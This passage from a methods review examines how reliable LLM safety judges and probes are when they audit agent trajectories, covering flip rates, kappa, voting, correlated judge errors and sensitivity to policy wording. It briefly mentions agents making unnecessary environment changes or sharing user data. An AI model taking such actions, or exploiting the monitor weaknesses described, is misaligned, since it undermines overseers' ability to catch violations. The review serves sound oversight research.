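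Some researchers regard a low kappa on rare labels as a statistical artefact. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges that read coding agents' logs agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 trajectories. Kappa was −0.01 for all three judges on whether an agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment. The researchers attribute this mainly to the "prevalence paradox". When violations are rare, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements lower kappa even though raw agreement is high.

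A low kappa is still a warning when violations are rare and agreement is high. If a judge and the annotators each flagged two of 200 trajectories but none in common, the judge would miss every violation the annotators found, yet agreement would be 98% and kappa −0.01. Rarity also cannot explain all of the low scores. Two of the judges had kappas of 0.08 and −0.01 on whether the agent had read the right files, although the benchmark recorded a failure to do so in more than a fifth of code-writing runs.

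An audit can avoid most of this argument by publishing the four counts in the table. Weng and colleagues show that kappa can be calculated from the flip rate and the two shares of "unsafe" verdicts, so a reader with the counts can work out all of these measures.

### Splitting the variance

Identical reruns show only one source of variation in the verdicts behind a certificate. If "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0, an assessor can split the total variance of the verdicts into parts:

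$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{agent run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge run}}$$

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, splits the variation in a monitor's verdicts into parts by source. The task part is large if some tasks lead to far more "unsafe" verdicts than others. The agent-run part comes from the agent behaving differently on the same task, the prompt part from equivalent wordings of the judge's instructions, and the judge-run part from identical reruns of the judge. Full models add interactions, such as a rewording that changes the verdict only on certain trajectories. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply related statistical models to AI benchmarks in a report for NIST.

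In the earlier example, an agent behaves unsafely in 10% of its runs on one task, and a fresh run receives an "unsafe" verdict with probability 0.108. The total variance of the verdict is 0.108 × 0.892, or about 0.096. The part that comes from rerunning the judge is the average of $q(1-q)$ over the agent's trajectories, which is exactly half the flip rate. The flip rate is about 5.3%, so this part is about 0.027, or 28% of the total. The remaining 0.070, or about 72%, comes from the agent. If the assessor collected many trajectories from this task and had the judge read each one repeatedly, alpha would equal the agent's share, about 0.72.

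To estimate all four parts, the assessor needs several agent runs per task, and several prompts and repeated judge runs for each stored trajectory. If any of these repetitions is missing, two of the parts cannot be separated. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects test results, ran each combination of question and wording once. Its estimate of the prompt effect may therefore include some run-to-run noise, so the paper treats it as an upper limit.

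A judge can look very reliable if the assessor only repeats identical runs. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated scores for 120 short texts from three judge models, four prompts and five runs of each combination. The median alpha across identical reruns was 0.93. The reliability of a single score fell to 0.74 when Kishore also counted differences in how prompts or models ranked the texts as error, and to 0.67 when differences in overall strictness counted too. For a certificate with a fixed limit on unsafe verdicts, 0.67 is the relevant figure, because a slightly stricter judge can push an agent over the limit.

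In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) separated the sources of variance in real safety verdicts. Three judges rated 141 chatbot responses, about 94% of which were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, while rerun noise and prompt wording each accounted for less than 0.5%. Most rerun noise cancels out in an average, but Messing notes that it is large for individual responses. An auditor who needs only the overall rate may therefore gain more from a second judge model than from extra reruns, while one who investigates single trajectories still needs the reruns.

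The choice of test cases can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling tasks with different average scores can push the share of "real" variance above its value on every single task. Similarly, adding blatant attacks and harmless tasks to a test set will usually raise alpha, even though the judge remains just as unstable on borderline cases. Reporting separate figures for each kind of task avoids this problem.

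### Reliable but wrong

These measures don't establish whether the verdicts are right. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and ran most of them three to five times on the same comparisons at temperature zero. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha across reruns, 0.992. But when the two answers swapped places, it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items, and on 36.7% in JudgeBench, a harder collection.

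If each pair has one right verdict, at least one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong, so the order effect alone implies an error rate of at least 9% on MT-Bench, averaged over both orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower alpha, 0.977, but a position flip rate of only 3.5%, so an assessor who chose between the two by alpha would have picked the judge with more position bias. A safety judge usually reads one trajectory at a time and has no answers to swap, but it can have other consistent biases, such as the sensitivity to clause order that Weng and colleagues found.

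Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement with humans on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap, because 84.9% agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.77. The agreement figure leaves out items that humans called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest. Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only if they cover the same items.

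A bias that all judges share can raise measured reliability. Kishore built one into the simulated scores by making the judge models reward longer texts more than the human raters did. Since every model and prompt favoured the same texts, the calculation counted the bias as a real difference between texts. The averaged scores also met the usual standards for agreement with humans. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between judge and human scores with the length of each text.

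To measure validity directly, the assessor must calculate sensitivity and specificity on trajectories with trusted labels. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of the trajectories are unsafe.

### The minimum for an audit report

Norman and colleagues recommend at least three reruns, a chance-corrected measure, and a test for bias. They also advise turning off response caching, because stored replies make the judge look perfectly repeatable. Ayyagari asks for at least five reruns and a confidence interval for the flip rate. Weng and colleagues' Judge Card, a reporting template, adds the judge's configuration and its sensitivity to policy wording. For a safety audit with few unsafe verdicts, a sensible minimum combines these recommendations with the counts from the rare-event example.

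| What to report | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Judge snapshot, prompt, settings, parsing rule, dates, number of reruns, caching | Which conditions stayed the same |
| Trajectories flagged in both runs, only the first, only the second, or neither, plus unusable replies | The data behind agreement and kappa |
| Flip rate over pairs of identical reruns, and the share of trajectories that waver | How often verdicts change, and on how many trajectories |
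| Share of unsafe verdicts that recur | Whether a second run would find the same problems |
| Kappa or alpha | How far agreement exceeds chance |
| Flip rates after a change of prompt and a change of judge model | Whether the result depends on the assessor's choices |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of labelled cases of each kind | How often the judge is right |

The percentages need confidence intervals. In the rare-event example, the flip rate of 1.0% has a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Of the first run's 10 unsafe verdicts, 5 recur, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 81% for the share that recur. An audit of this size can show that the judge seldom changes its verdict, but it gives only a rough idea of how many unsafe verdicts would recur. With more than two runs, the assessor should calculate the interval by resampling whole trajectories, as Weng and colleagues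 do, because repeated verdicts on one trajectory are not independent evidence.

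## How often identical reruns disagree, and what voting repairs

Several research groups have run a judge repeatedly on the same input and counted how often its verdict changed. At temperature zero, two runs disagreed on about 0.1% to 10% of items, depending on the judge and on how many close cases the test contained. Only some of these experiments used agent trajectories. The largest experiments asked the judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

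### Reruns on agent trajectories

The flip rates of 0.7% to 6.8% that Weng and colleagues measured do concern agent safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, followed by Gemini-3-Flash (1.1%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (5.0%), GPT-5.6-sol (6.3%) and GPT-5.4-mini (6.8%). GPT-5.6-sol is a frontier-scale model and the other four are small and cheap, so more capable judges are not necessarily more consistent. Gemini's rate excludes items with unusable replies, which makes that judge look better than it would in practice. Three reruns per item were enough for these averages, since doubling the number to six changed no rate by more than 0.4 percentage points.

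*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise and avoid risks, gives similar figures. Three judges each labelled the safety of 84 samples three times at temperature zero. All three labels matched on 83 samples with Opus, 82 with Gemini and 79 with GPT 5.4. If the label has two possible values, these results imply flip rates of about 0.8%, 1.6% and 4.0%. Only eight of the 252 sets of three labels contained a disagreement, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain.

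Judges also give inconsistent verdicts on whether an agent succeeded, which is often a more factual question. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each judged 100 trajectories three times. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on six trajectories and Gemini on four, so the chance that two runs disagreed on a trajectory was about 4% for GPT-5-mini and 3% for Gemini.

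Graded scores can look less stable than verdicts. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) twice scored the safety of skills that language models had written for agents, using the same three tasks each time. The rank correlation between the runs was only 0.61, although the average score moved by 0.10. Several safety scores were close to the maximum, so tiny changes were enough to reorder the skills. Kappa is similarly sensitive to small changes when labels are rare.

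### Reruns on pairs of answers

Ayyagari ran the largest of these experiments, with four judges on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer and repeated each comparison ten times. Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, gave 5,000 comparisons, and AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts, gave 8,050.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
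|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The judges differed mainly in how many comparisons got different verdicts across identical runs. On those comparisons, two runs of any given judge disagreed 34% to 40% of the time. Most of these comparisons were toss-ups. With Gemini on Arena-Hard, only 26% of them had one run that differed from the other nine, and half split three to seven or more evenly.

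The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not turn off response caching. Caching could partly explain Haiku's very low rate, but Haiku was also the steadiest judge in Weng and colleagues' study, so some of the difference probably comes from the model.

Gemini's rankings of the ten models hardly changed between runs, because random flips partly cancel over hundreds of verdicts. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, and every model stayed on the same side of the reference. Only adjacent models further down the ranking changed places, such as two Llama models that swapped in four of the ten AlpacaEval runs. Sonnet 4.5 was noisier, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed between more than half of all pairs of runs.

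Yagubyan used a harsher test, in which an average of 13.6% of runs differed from the majority verdict. The judges were two small OpenAI models at temperature 1, and the paired answers were deliberately close in quality. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

Disagreement rates also varied widely between questions. On the median question, only 4% of one judge's runs and 6% of the other's differed from the majority, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. At temperature zero, with ten runs per question, the average rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

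Judges are usually less consistent on harder comparisons. Norman and colleagues found that the average alpha across reruns fell from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Some judges were exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an alpha of about 0.98 on both.

### Whether the results carry over to safety verdicts

Safety judges, like the judges that compare answers, can give different verdicts on identical reruns, because both kinds run on the same sort of servers and choose tokens in the same way. Weng and colleagues and *AURA-Eval* confirm that safety verdicts change even at temperature zero. The rates measured for answer comparisons do not carry over, because a safety judge reads a much longer text, applies a written policy and usually has no "tie" option, and because the share of close cases differs from one test to another.

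An audit in which most trajectories are plainly harmless would probably have a lower flip rate than Weng and colleagues' sample, which contained many ambiguous cases. But simple-looking trajectories do not always get consistent verdicts. Reruns of GPT-5.4-mini varied more on the benchmark with shorter, more formulaic trajectories than on the other benchmark. An assessor therefore has to measure the flip rate using the audit's own judge and a sample of its trajectories.

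### Probes that read a model's internal state

When a judge writes an explanation, rounding errors can change the text at many points, and the changed text can change the verdict. An *activation probe* avoids this. It is a small classifier that computes its verdict directly from activations, the numbers a language model produces internally while it processes text. A probe also adds little compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

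In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether the numerical noise that affects judges also affects probes. The experiment used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batches of 4, 8 or 16 inputs, and three number formats. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration, applied it to the same examples under pairs of configurations, and compared the verdicts one by one. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, so the results do not directly concern safety.

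When the probes read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When they read the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed. Nearly all of the increase came from examples in which the model generated different text in the two runs. On those, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the generated tokens matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts.

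Probes are steadier than the models they read. In BF16, changing the batch size flipped 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1% of the models' first tokens. The difference arises because a probe chooses between two classes that are usually far apart, while a model chooses among a huge number of tokens, several of which may be nearly tied.

When an assessor applies a probe to a stored trajectory, the text is fixed, so the low rate for prompts applies. The higher rate applies when a probe monitors a model as it writes, because the text can differ between runs. Khatri expects safety probes to flip more often than these did, because their cases are harder and lie closer to the decision boundary. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which commercial providers rarely give to outsiders.

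### What a majority vote changes

The usual remedy for random variation is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose a judge gives its less common verdict on a trajectory with probability $q$, independently in each run. That verdict wins a vote of five if it appears at least three times:

$$P = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

If a single run returns the less common verdict with probability $q = 0.1$, the majority of five independent runs returns it with probability 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. The vote therefore removes more than nine tenths of the risk. For $q = 0.5$, the probability is 50% for both a single run and the vote, and adding more votes doesn't change it.

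| Chance of the less common verdict in one run | Chance that it wins a vote of 5 | Chance that it wins a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting therefore works best on trajectories whose verdicts seldom change between reruns. At $q = 0.4$, the assessor needs about 65 votes to bring the chance that the majority vote returns the less common verdict below 5%, and at $q = 0.45$ about 270.

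Ayyagari's data suggest that most wavering cases are the difficult kind. Suppose that on the comparisons where Gemini's verdict can waver, the probability of a given verdict is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then about 41% of run pairs should disagree on comparisons whose verdict changes at least once in ten runs. The measured figure on Arena-Hard was 39.6%. Under this assumption, a majority vote over five runs lowers the overall flip rate from 4.9% to about 3.2%, so five times as many runs remove only about a third of the flips. Halving the rate from there takes roughly four times as many runs per vote.

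Yagubyan measured the effect of voting by drawing smaller sets of runs from the 50 on each question. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time on average. A vote of three runs was enough to reach 90%, and a vote of 11 was enough to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority, so a vote can match it 95% of the time and still be wrong more than 5% of the time. When a question splits the runs evenly, the 50-run majority also depends partly on chance.

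Running the judge the same number of times on every trajectory is wasteful. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 runs to find the borderline cases, then 20 to 50 runs on those. The extra runs may not settle the verdict, but they show how the judge's verdicts split, so the assessor can report "unsafe in 21 of 50 runs" instead of "safe".

A majority vote can also make a judge worse, because it favors the verdict the judge gives more often, even when that verdict is wrong. If a judge flags a certain unsafe trajectory in 40% of its runs, a vote of five runs flags it only 32% of the time, and a vote of 11 only 25%.

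For rare violations, it works better to flag a trajectory if at least one of five runs flags it. The same trajectory then has a 92% chance of being caught, but false alarms also increase. A safe trajectory that the judge wrongly flags in 2% of runs has a 9.6% chance of being flagged, compared with less than 0.01% under majority voting. The rule makes sense if a person checks the flags.

### Shared errors and effective votes

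Reruns of one judge can be independent for any given trajectory and still share most of their errors. If a judge misreads a certain kind of trajectory in 95% of its runs, five votes on such a trajectory will nearly all be wrong. A panel of different models might do better if they make different mistakes.

The amount of information in a panel depends on how strongly its errors correlate. Suppose that each of $n$ judges is wrong with probability $p$. Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Each score has variance $p(1-p)$, and if every pair of judges has correlation $\rho$, each pair has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The average of the $n$ scores contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, all divided by $n^2$:

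$$\text{Var} = \frac{n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{n^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For $m$ independent judges, the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the number of *effective votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0$, every vote counts in full. With $\rho = 1$, the whole panel is worth one vote. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or district tend to give similar answers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply it to AI auditors in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*

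Repeated votes from a single model are equivalent to very few independent votes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of one repeatedly sampled Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Panels of one MiniMax model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3. Combining model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent either.

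Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

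effective votes. However many similar judges joined, the total would stay below 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges already provided 1.96.

Kohli repeated the test on three other question sets. SNLI has the same task as MNLI, the original set. The task in AlphaNLI is to pick the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best single judge |
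|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, but an assessor needs labelled cases to know which judge is best. Without labels, a panel is a reasonable choice. On MNLI, the panel beat the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5%, which is what an assessor could expect from picking one judge at random.

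Hard questions and disagreement about the answers do not seem to fully explain why the judges fail together. In Kohli's tests, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On MNLI, a simulation in which judges erred independently at each level of difficulty gave about 94% accuracy, 22 percentage points more than the panel achieved. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including weights based on the correct answers, no method that worked consistently recovered more than 11% of the shortfall.

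The number of effective votes depends on the panel and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which gives about 3.5 effective votes. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, the difference looked statistically significant only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

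None of these experiments measured error correlation on agent-safety trajectories, where judges could share fewer errors or more. An assessor with a few hundred labelled trajectories can calculate $\rho$ directly, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using such trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose the voting method. Until someone does this for safety judges, a unanimous panel deserves much less confidence than its size suggests. In Kohli's MNLI test, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

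### When a person should decide

Disagreement between judges is a good sign that a case needs a closer look. Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous, but the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented. More votes from similar models would add little in split cases, but a human reviewer brings information that the models may all lack.

Outvoting a dissenting judge can also hide a real problem. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of the psychological safety of chatbots, found that judges disagreed about clinical safety in a consistent pattern. It argues against averaging the scores when one judge disagrees with the rest on the most safety-critical cases. That judge may have noticed something the others missed or may be badly calibrated, and counting votes cannot show which.

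A person should also check "unsafe" verdicts even when the judges agree. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, annotators graded the same work without seeing the judge's verdicts. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The rate is uncertain with so few fails, but an assessor who counted every fail as a violation could easily overstate how often agents act unsafely.

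The small error rate among passes also matters because there are so many passes. In the earlier example, a judge flags 18 of 1,000 trajectories. If the *ShellBench* rates applied, about 7 of the 18 flags would be false, and about 35 of the 982 passed trajectories would contain a violation. The real figures would depend on the judge and on how common violations are, but the review should still include a random sample of trajectories that every run passed.

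Human review on this scale is practical. Suppose the assessor runs the judge twice on the 1,000 trajectories and the verdict changes on 68, the highest rate Weng and colleagues found. Adding the 18 that the first run flagged gives at most 86 trajectories to review. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 57 hours to read them at 10,000 words each, compared with 667 hours for all 1,000.

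Ghanem and Al-Bander's model shows why one unrelated reviewer can be worth more than many similar judges. If a shared blind spot hides a fraction $\gamma$ of violations from every judge in a family, and each judge independently misses a fraction $m$ of the rest, then $k$ judges together miss

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,m^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, one judge misses 28% of violations and three together miss 10.7%. Adding more judges can't bring the miss rate below 10%. A single judge and a person who independently misses 28% would together miss 0.28 × 0.28, or 7.8%.

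The person's errors are only assumed to be independent of the judge's. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were hard for everyone. Similarly, both the judge and a tired reader may miss one harmful command buried in the routine output of a long trajectory.

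Sometimes the reviewers disagree with each other as well. If they disagree because the policy does not cover the case, adding votes or reviewers cannot produce the right verdict. The people who wrote the policy have to clarify the rule, or the assessor has to report the case as unresolved.

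## Changes of policy wording, output handling and judge model

Suppose a second laboratory wants to confirm the certificate in the earlier example. It receives the same 1,000 stored trajectories and a policy with the same content, but it writes its own prompt, uses its own software to prepare the records and parse the replies, and perhaps uses a different judge model. The first laboratory counted 18 "unsafe" verdicts against a limit of 20, so the agent would fail if the second laboratory counted three more.

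Identical reruns cannot show how much a monitor's results depend on the policy wording, output handling or judge model. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that an assessor has to vary the wording of a judge's instructions to learn whether that wording affects the judge's decisions.

### The same policy in different words

In Weng and colleagues' study of agent safety, the base policy requires the judge to return "unsafe" if the agent does any of six things, such as sharing user data without authorisation or taking a consequential action that the user did not verify. A separate language model rewrote the policy in three ways that should not change its meaning. One example is the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The first rewrite changes the syntax, for instance to the passive voice. The second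 uses synonyms, so "must not share" becomes "is prohibited from disclosing". The third puts the exception first, so the clause begins with when sharing is acceptable and then classes all other sharing as a violation.

Three annotators checked whether each rewrite preserved six features of the original:

- the force of the obligation ("must" or "should")
- the behaviour it covers
- the exceptions
- who has to justify an action
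- the default verdict when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk must be to count as unsafe

A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six features intact. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

Without this check, a critic could say that the verdicts changed because the policy changed. Some doubt remains even with it, because the paper's synonym example also replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", and a lawyer might treat the result as a different rule.

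Some verdicts would have changed on an identical rerun anyway, so the researchers subtract that rate:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = P(\text{flip after rewrite}) - P(\text{flip on identical rerun})$$

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite and 6.8% on identical reruns, so rewording added only about one percentage point. The rewrite figures alone would make it look like the least stable judge.

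| Judge | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Moving exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, at up to 9.1%, while changes in syntax had the largest effect on Gemini. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge, showed no excess flips.

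The subtraction may be slightly too large. The researchers use the majority of three reruns as the reference verdict for each trajectory, and a new run differs from a majority less often than from another single run. If a judge gives its less common verdict 10% of the time, a new run differs from the majority about 12% of the time and from another single run about 18% of the time. If the researchers measured the flips against that majority, a judge unaffected by wording would get a negative excess flip rate, and they could miss a small real effect in GPT-5.6-sol.

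One of DeepSeek's flips shows how rewording can affect a judge's reasoning. An agent had republished copyrighted public-health content, and human annotators had labelled this safe. DeepSeek also returned "safe" in three identical reruns and after the change of syntax. After the other two rewrites, it returned "unsafe" on the grounds that the agent had not checked whether it was authorised to use the material.

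The four small judges rarely flipped on the same trajectories. For any two of them, both flipped on less than a fifth of the trajectories where at least one did. This suggests that the flips are due more to the individual judges than to a set of especially difficult cases.

Even text unrelated to the rules can make a judge stricter. Adding a version number and a review log to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". These figures include any changes that would also have occurred on a rerun with the original policy. With Claude Haiku, 7 of 200 verdicts changed, all from "safe" to "unsafe". A laboratory whose document template includes such details could fail an agent that another laboratory passes.

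Results for one policy are also a poor guide to results for another. When the researchers repeated the test with a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate rose from 1.1% to 6.1% and Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Among the four small judges, the one that had been least sensitive to rewording became the most sensitive.

### Stricter and more lenient policies

A judge that ignored the policy completely would do perfectly well on these rewrites. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves more generally that a judge which always gives the same answer is perfectly invariant. Weng and colleagues therefore also require verdicts to change when the policy changes in substance.

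This test used a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six categories. The strict policy uses phrases such as "no exceptions" and instructs the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy requires clear and significant violations and instructs the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed from 32% of verdicts for Claude Haiku to 71% for DeepSeek, the lowest and highest rates among the five judges. Of the 516 changes across all judges, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should be under a more lenient policy.

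In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges changed many more verdicts after a real change than after cosmetic ones. Even Gemini, the judge most sensitive to rewording, changed 35% of its verdicts after the real change and 7.6% after the cosmetic ones, and the gap was wider for the others. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength, but they do support the weaker claim that some verdicts depend on wording as well as content.

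ASSEBench, one of the benchmarks, gives each trajectory two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. On trajectories where the two labels agreed, the real change still altered 30% to 68% of the four small judges' verdicts. The labellers did not use the researchers' policies, so some of these changes may be justified, but rates this high suggest that the judges overreact to instructions about strictness.

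### Flips on clear cases

The third requirement is that a judge's verdicts change mainly on ambiguous cases. Weng and colleagues call a case clear if its strict and lenient human labels agree, and they call a flip *unreasonable* if it occurs on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite. Such flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips for the four small judges, and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol. Excluding rewrites that move an exception, which might change a reader's emphasis, lowers the range for the small judges to 15% to 34%.

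Unlike the excess flip rate, the share of flips that were unreasonable includes flips that would have occurred on identical reruns. Three of the five kinds of rewrite in the calculation were equivalent, and two thirds of the cases were clear for most judges. If flips occurred at random, 3/5 × 2/3 = 40% of them would therefore be unreasonable. DeepSeek's 43% is close to this figure, and GPT-5.6-sol's 31% is below it. Rewording did not make GPT-5.6-sol flip more often than rerunning did, so rerun noise could account for all of its unreasonable flips.

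The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and about 6.5% for Gemini. The first three had nearly the same rates on ambiguous cases, at 3.8%, 4.0% and 3.3%. The small judges are therefore sensitive to wording even in cases where the answer is uncontested.

### The Judge Card and the Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues propose that benchmarks publish the results of all three tests on a Judge Card. The card would also list the judge's snapshot, the audit date, the policy, the test items, the temperature, the output format and the rules for parsing and retries. A second laboratory could use the card to see which conditions it has to match.

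The card ends with a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\,]\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the excess flip rate for the three equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of unreasonable flips. The paper calls scores of at least 0.8 robust, at least 0.6 moderate, at least 0.4 fragile, and anything lower unreliable.

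| Judge | Lost to excess flips | Lost to wrong direction | Lost to unreasonable flips | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

Most of each deduction comes from the unreasonable share, the one component that includes rerun noise. GPT-5.6-sol counts as "fragile" for this reason alone.

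The unreasonable share can also lower a judge's score when the judge improves. Suppose a judge has no excess flips and always moves in the right direction. It flips 100 times, 30 of them unreasonably, and scores 0.55. If a new version avoids 40 of the flips on ambiguous cases and changes nothing else, the unreasonable share rises from 30% to 50% and the score falls to 0.25.

The researchers say that the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is, and they publish the components so that readers can choose other weights. They also tried 2,000 random sets of weights on the four small judges, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every case. They chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst score, 0.03 for Gemini, would be close to zero. They then stress that the best and worst judges differ by a factor of more than 20, but that factor depends on the multiplier. With a multiplier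 of 4, the scores would be about 0.76 and 0.22, a factor of about 3.4.

DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when the researchers collected the data again, possibly because the provider had changed the model, and it was 0.66 under the second policy. The paper therefore rated the same judge "unreliable", "fragile" and "moderate". The separate results on the card are more useful to an assessor than the score, especially if the card covers the assessor's own policy. Weng and colleagues caution that they have not tested policies with hundreds of clauses, which some organisations use.

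### Malformed replies and forced verdicts

A verdict can also change because of the software that reads the judge's reply. Unreadable replies had already excluded 55 of Gemini's 300 items. On the remaining items, Gemini gave malformed answers in 153 of the 735 comparisons between original and reworded policies. Leaving these out gives the excess flip rate of 7.6%. Counting each as a flip raises the rate to 26.6% and lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.03. Requiring structured output might have helped, but Gemini's interface accepted that setting and still returned ordinary prose.

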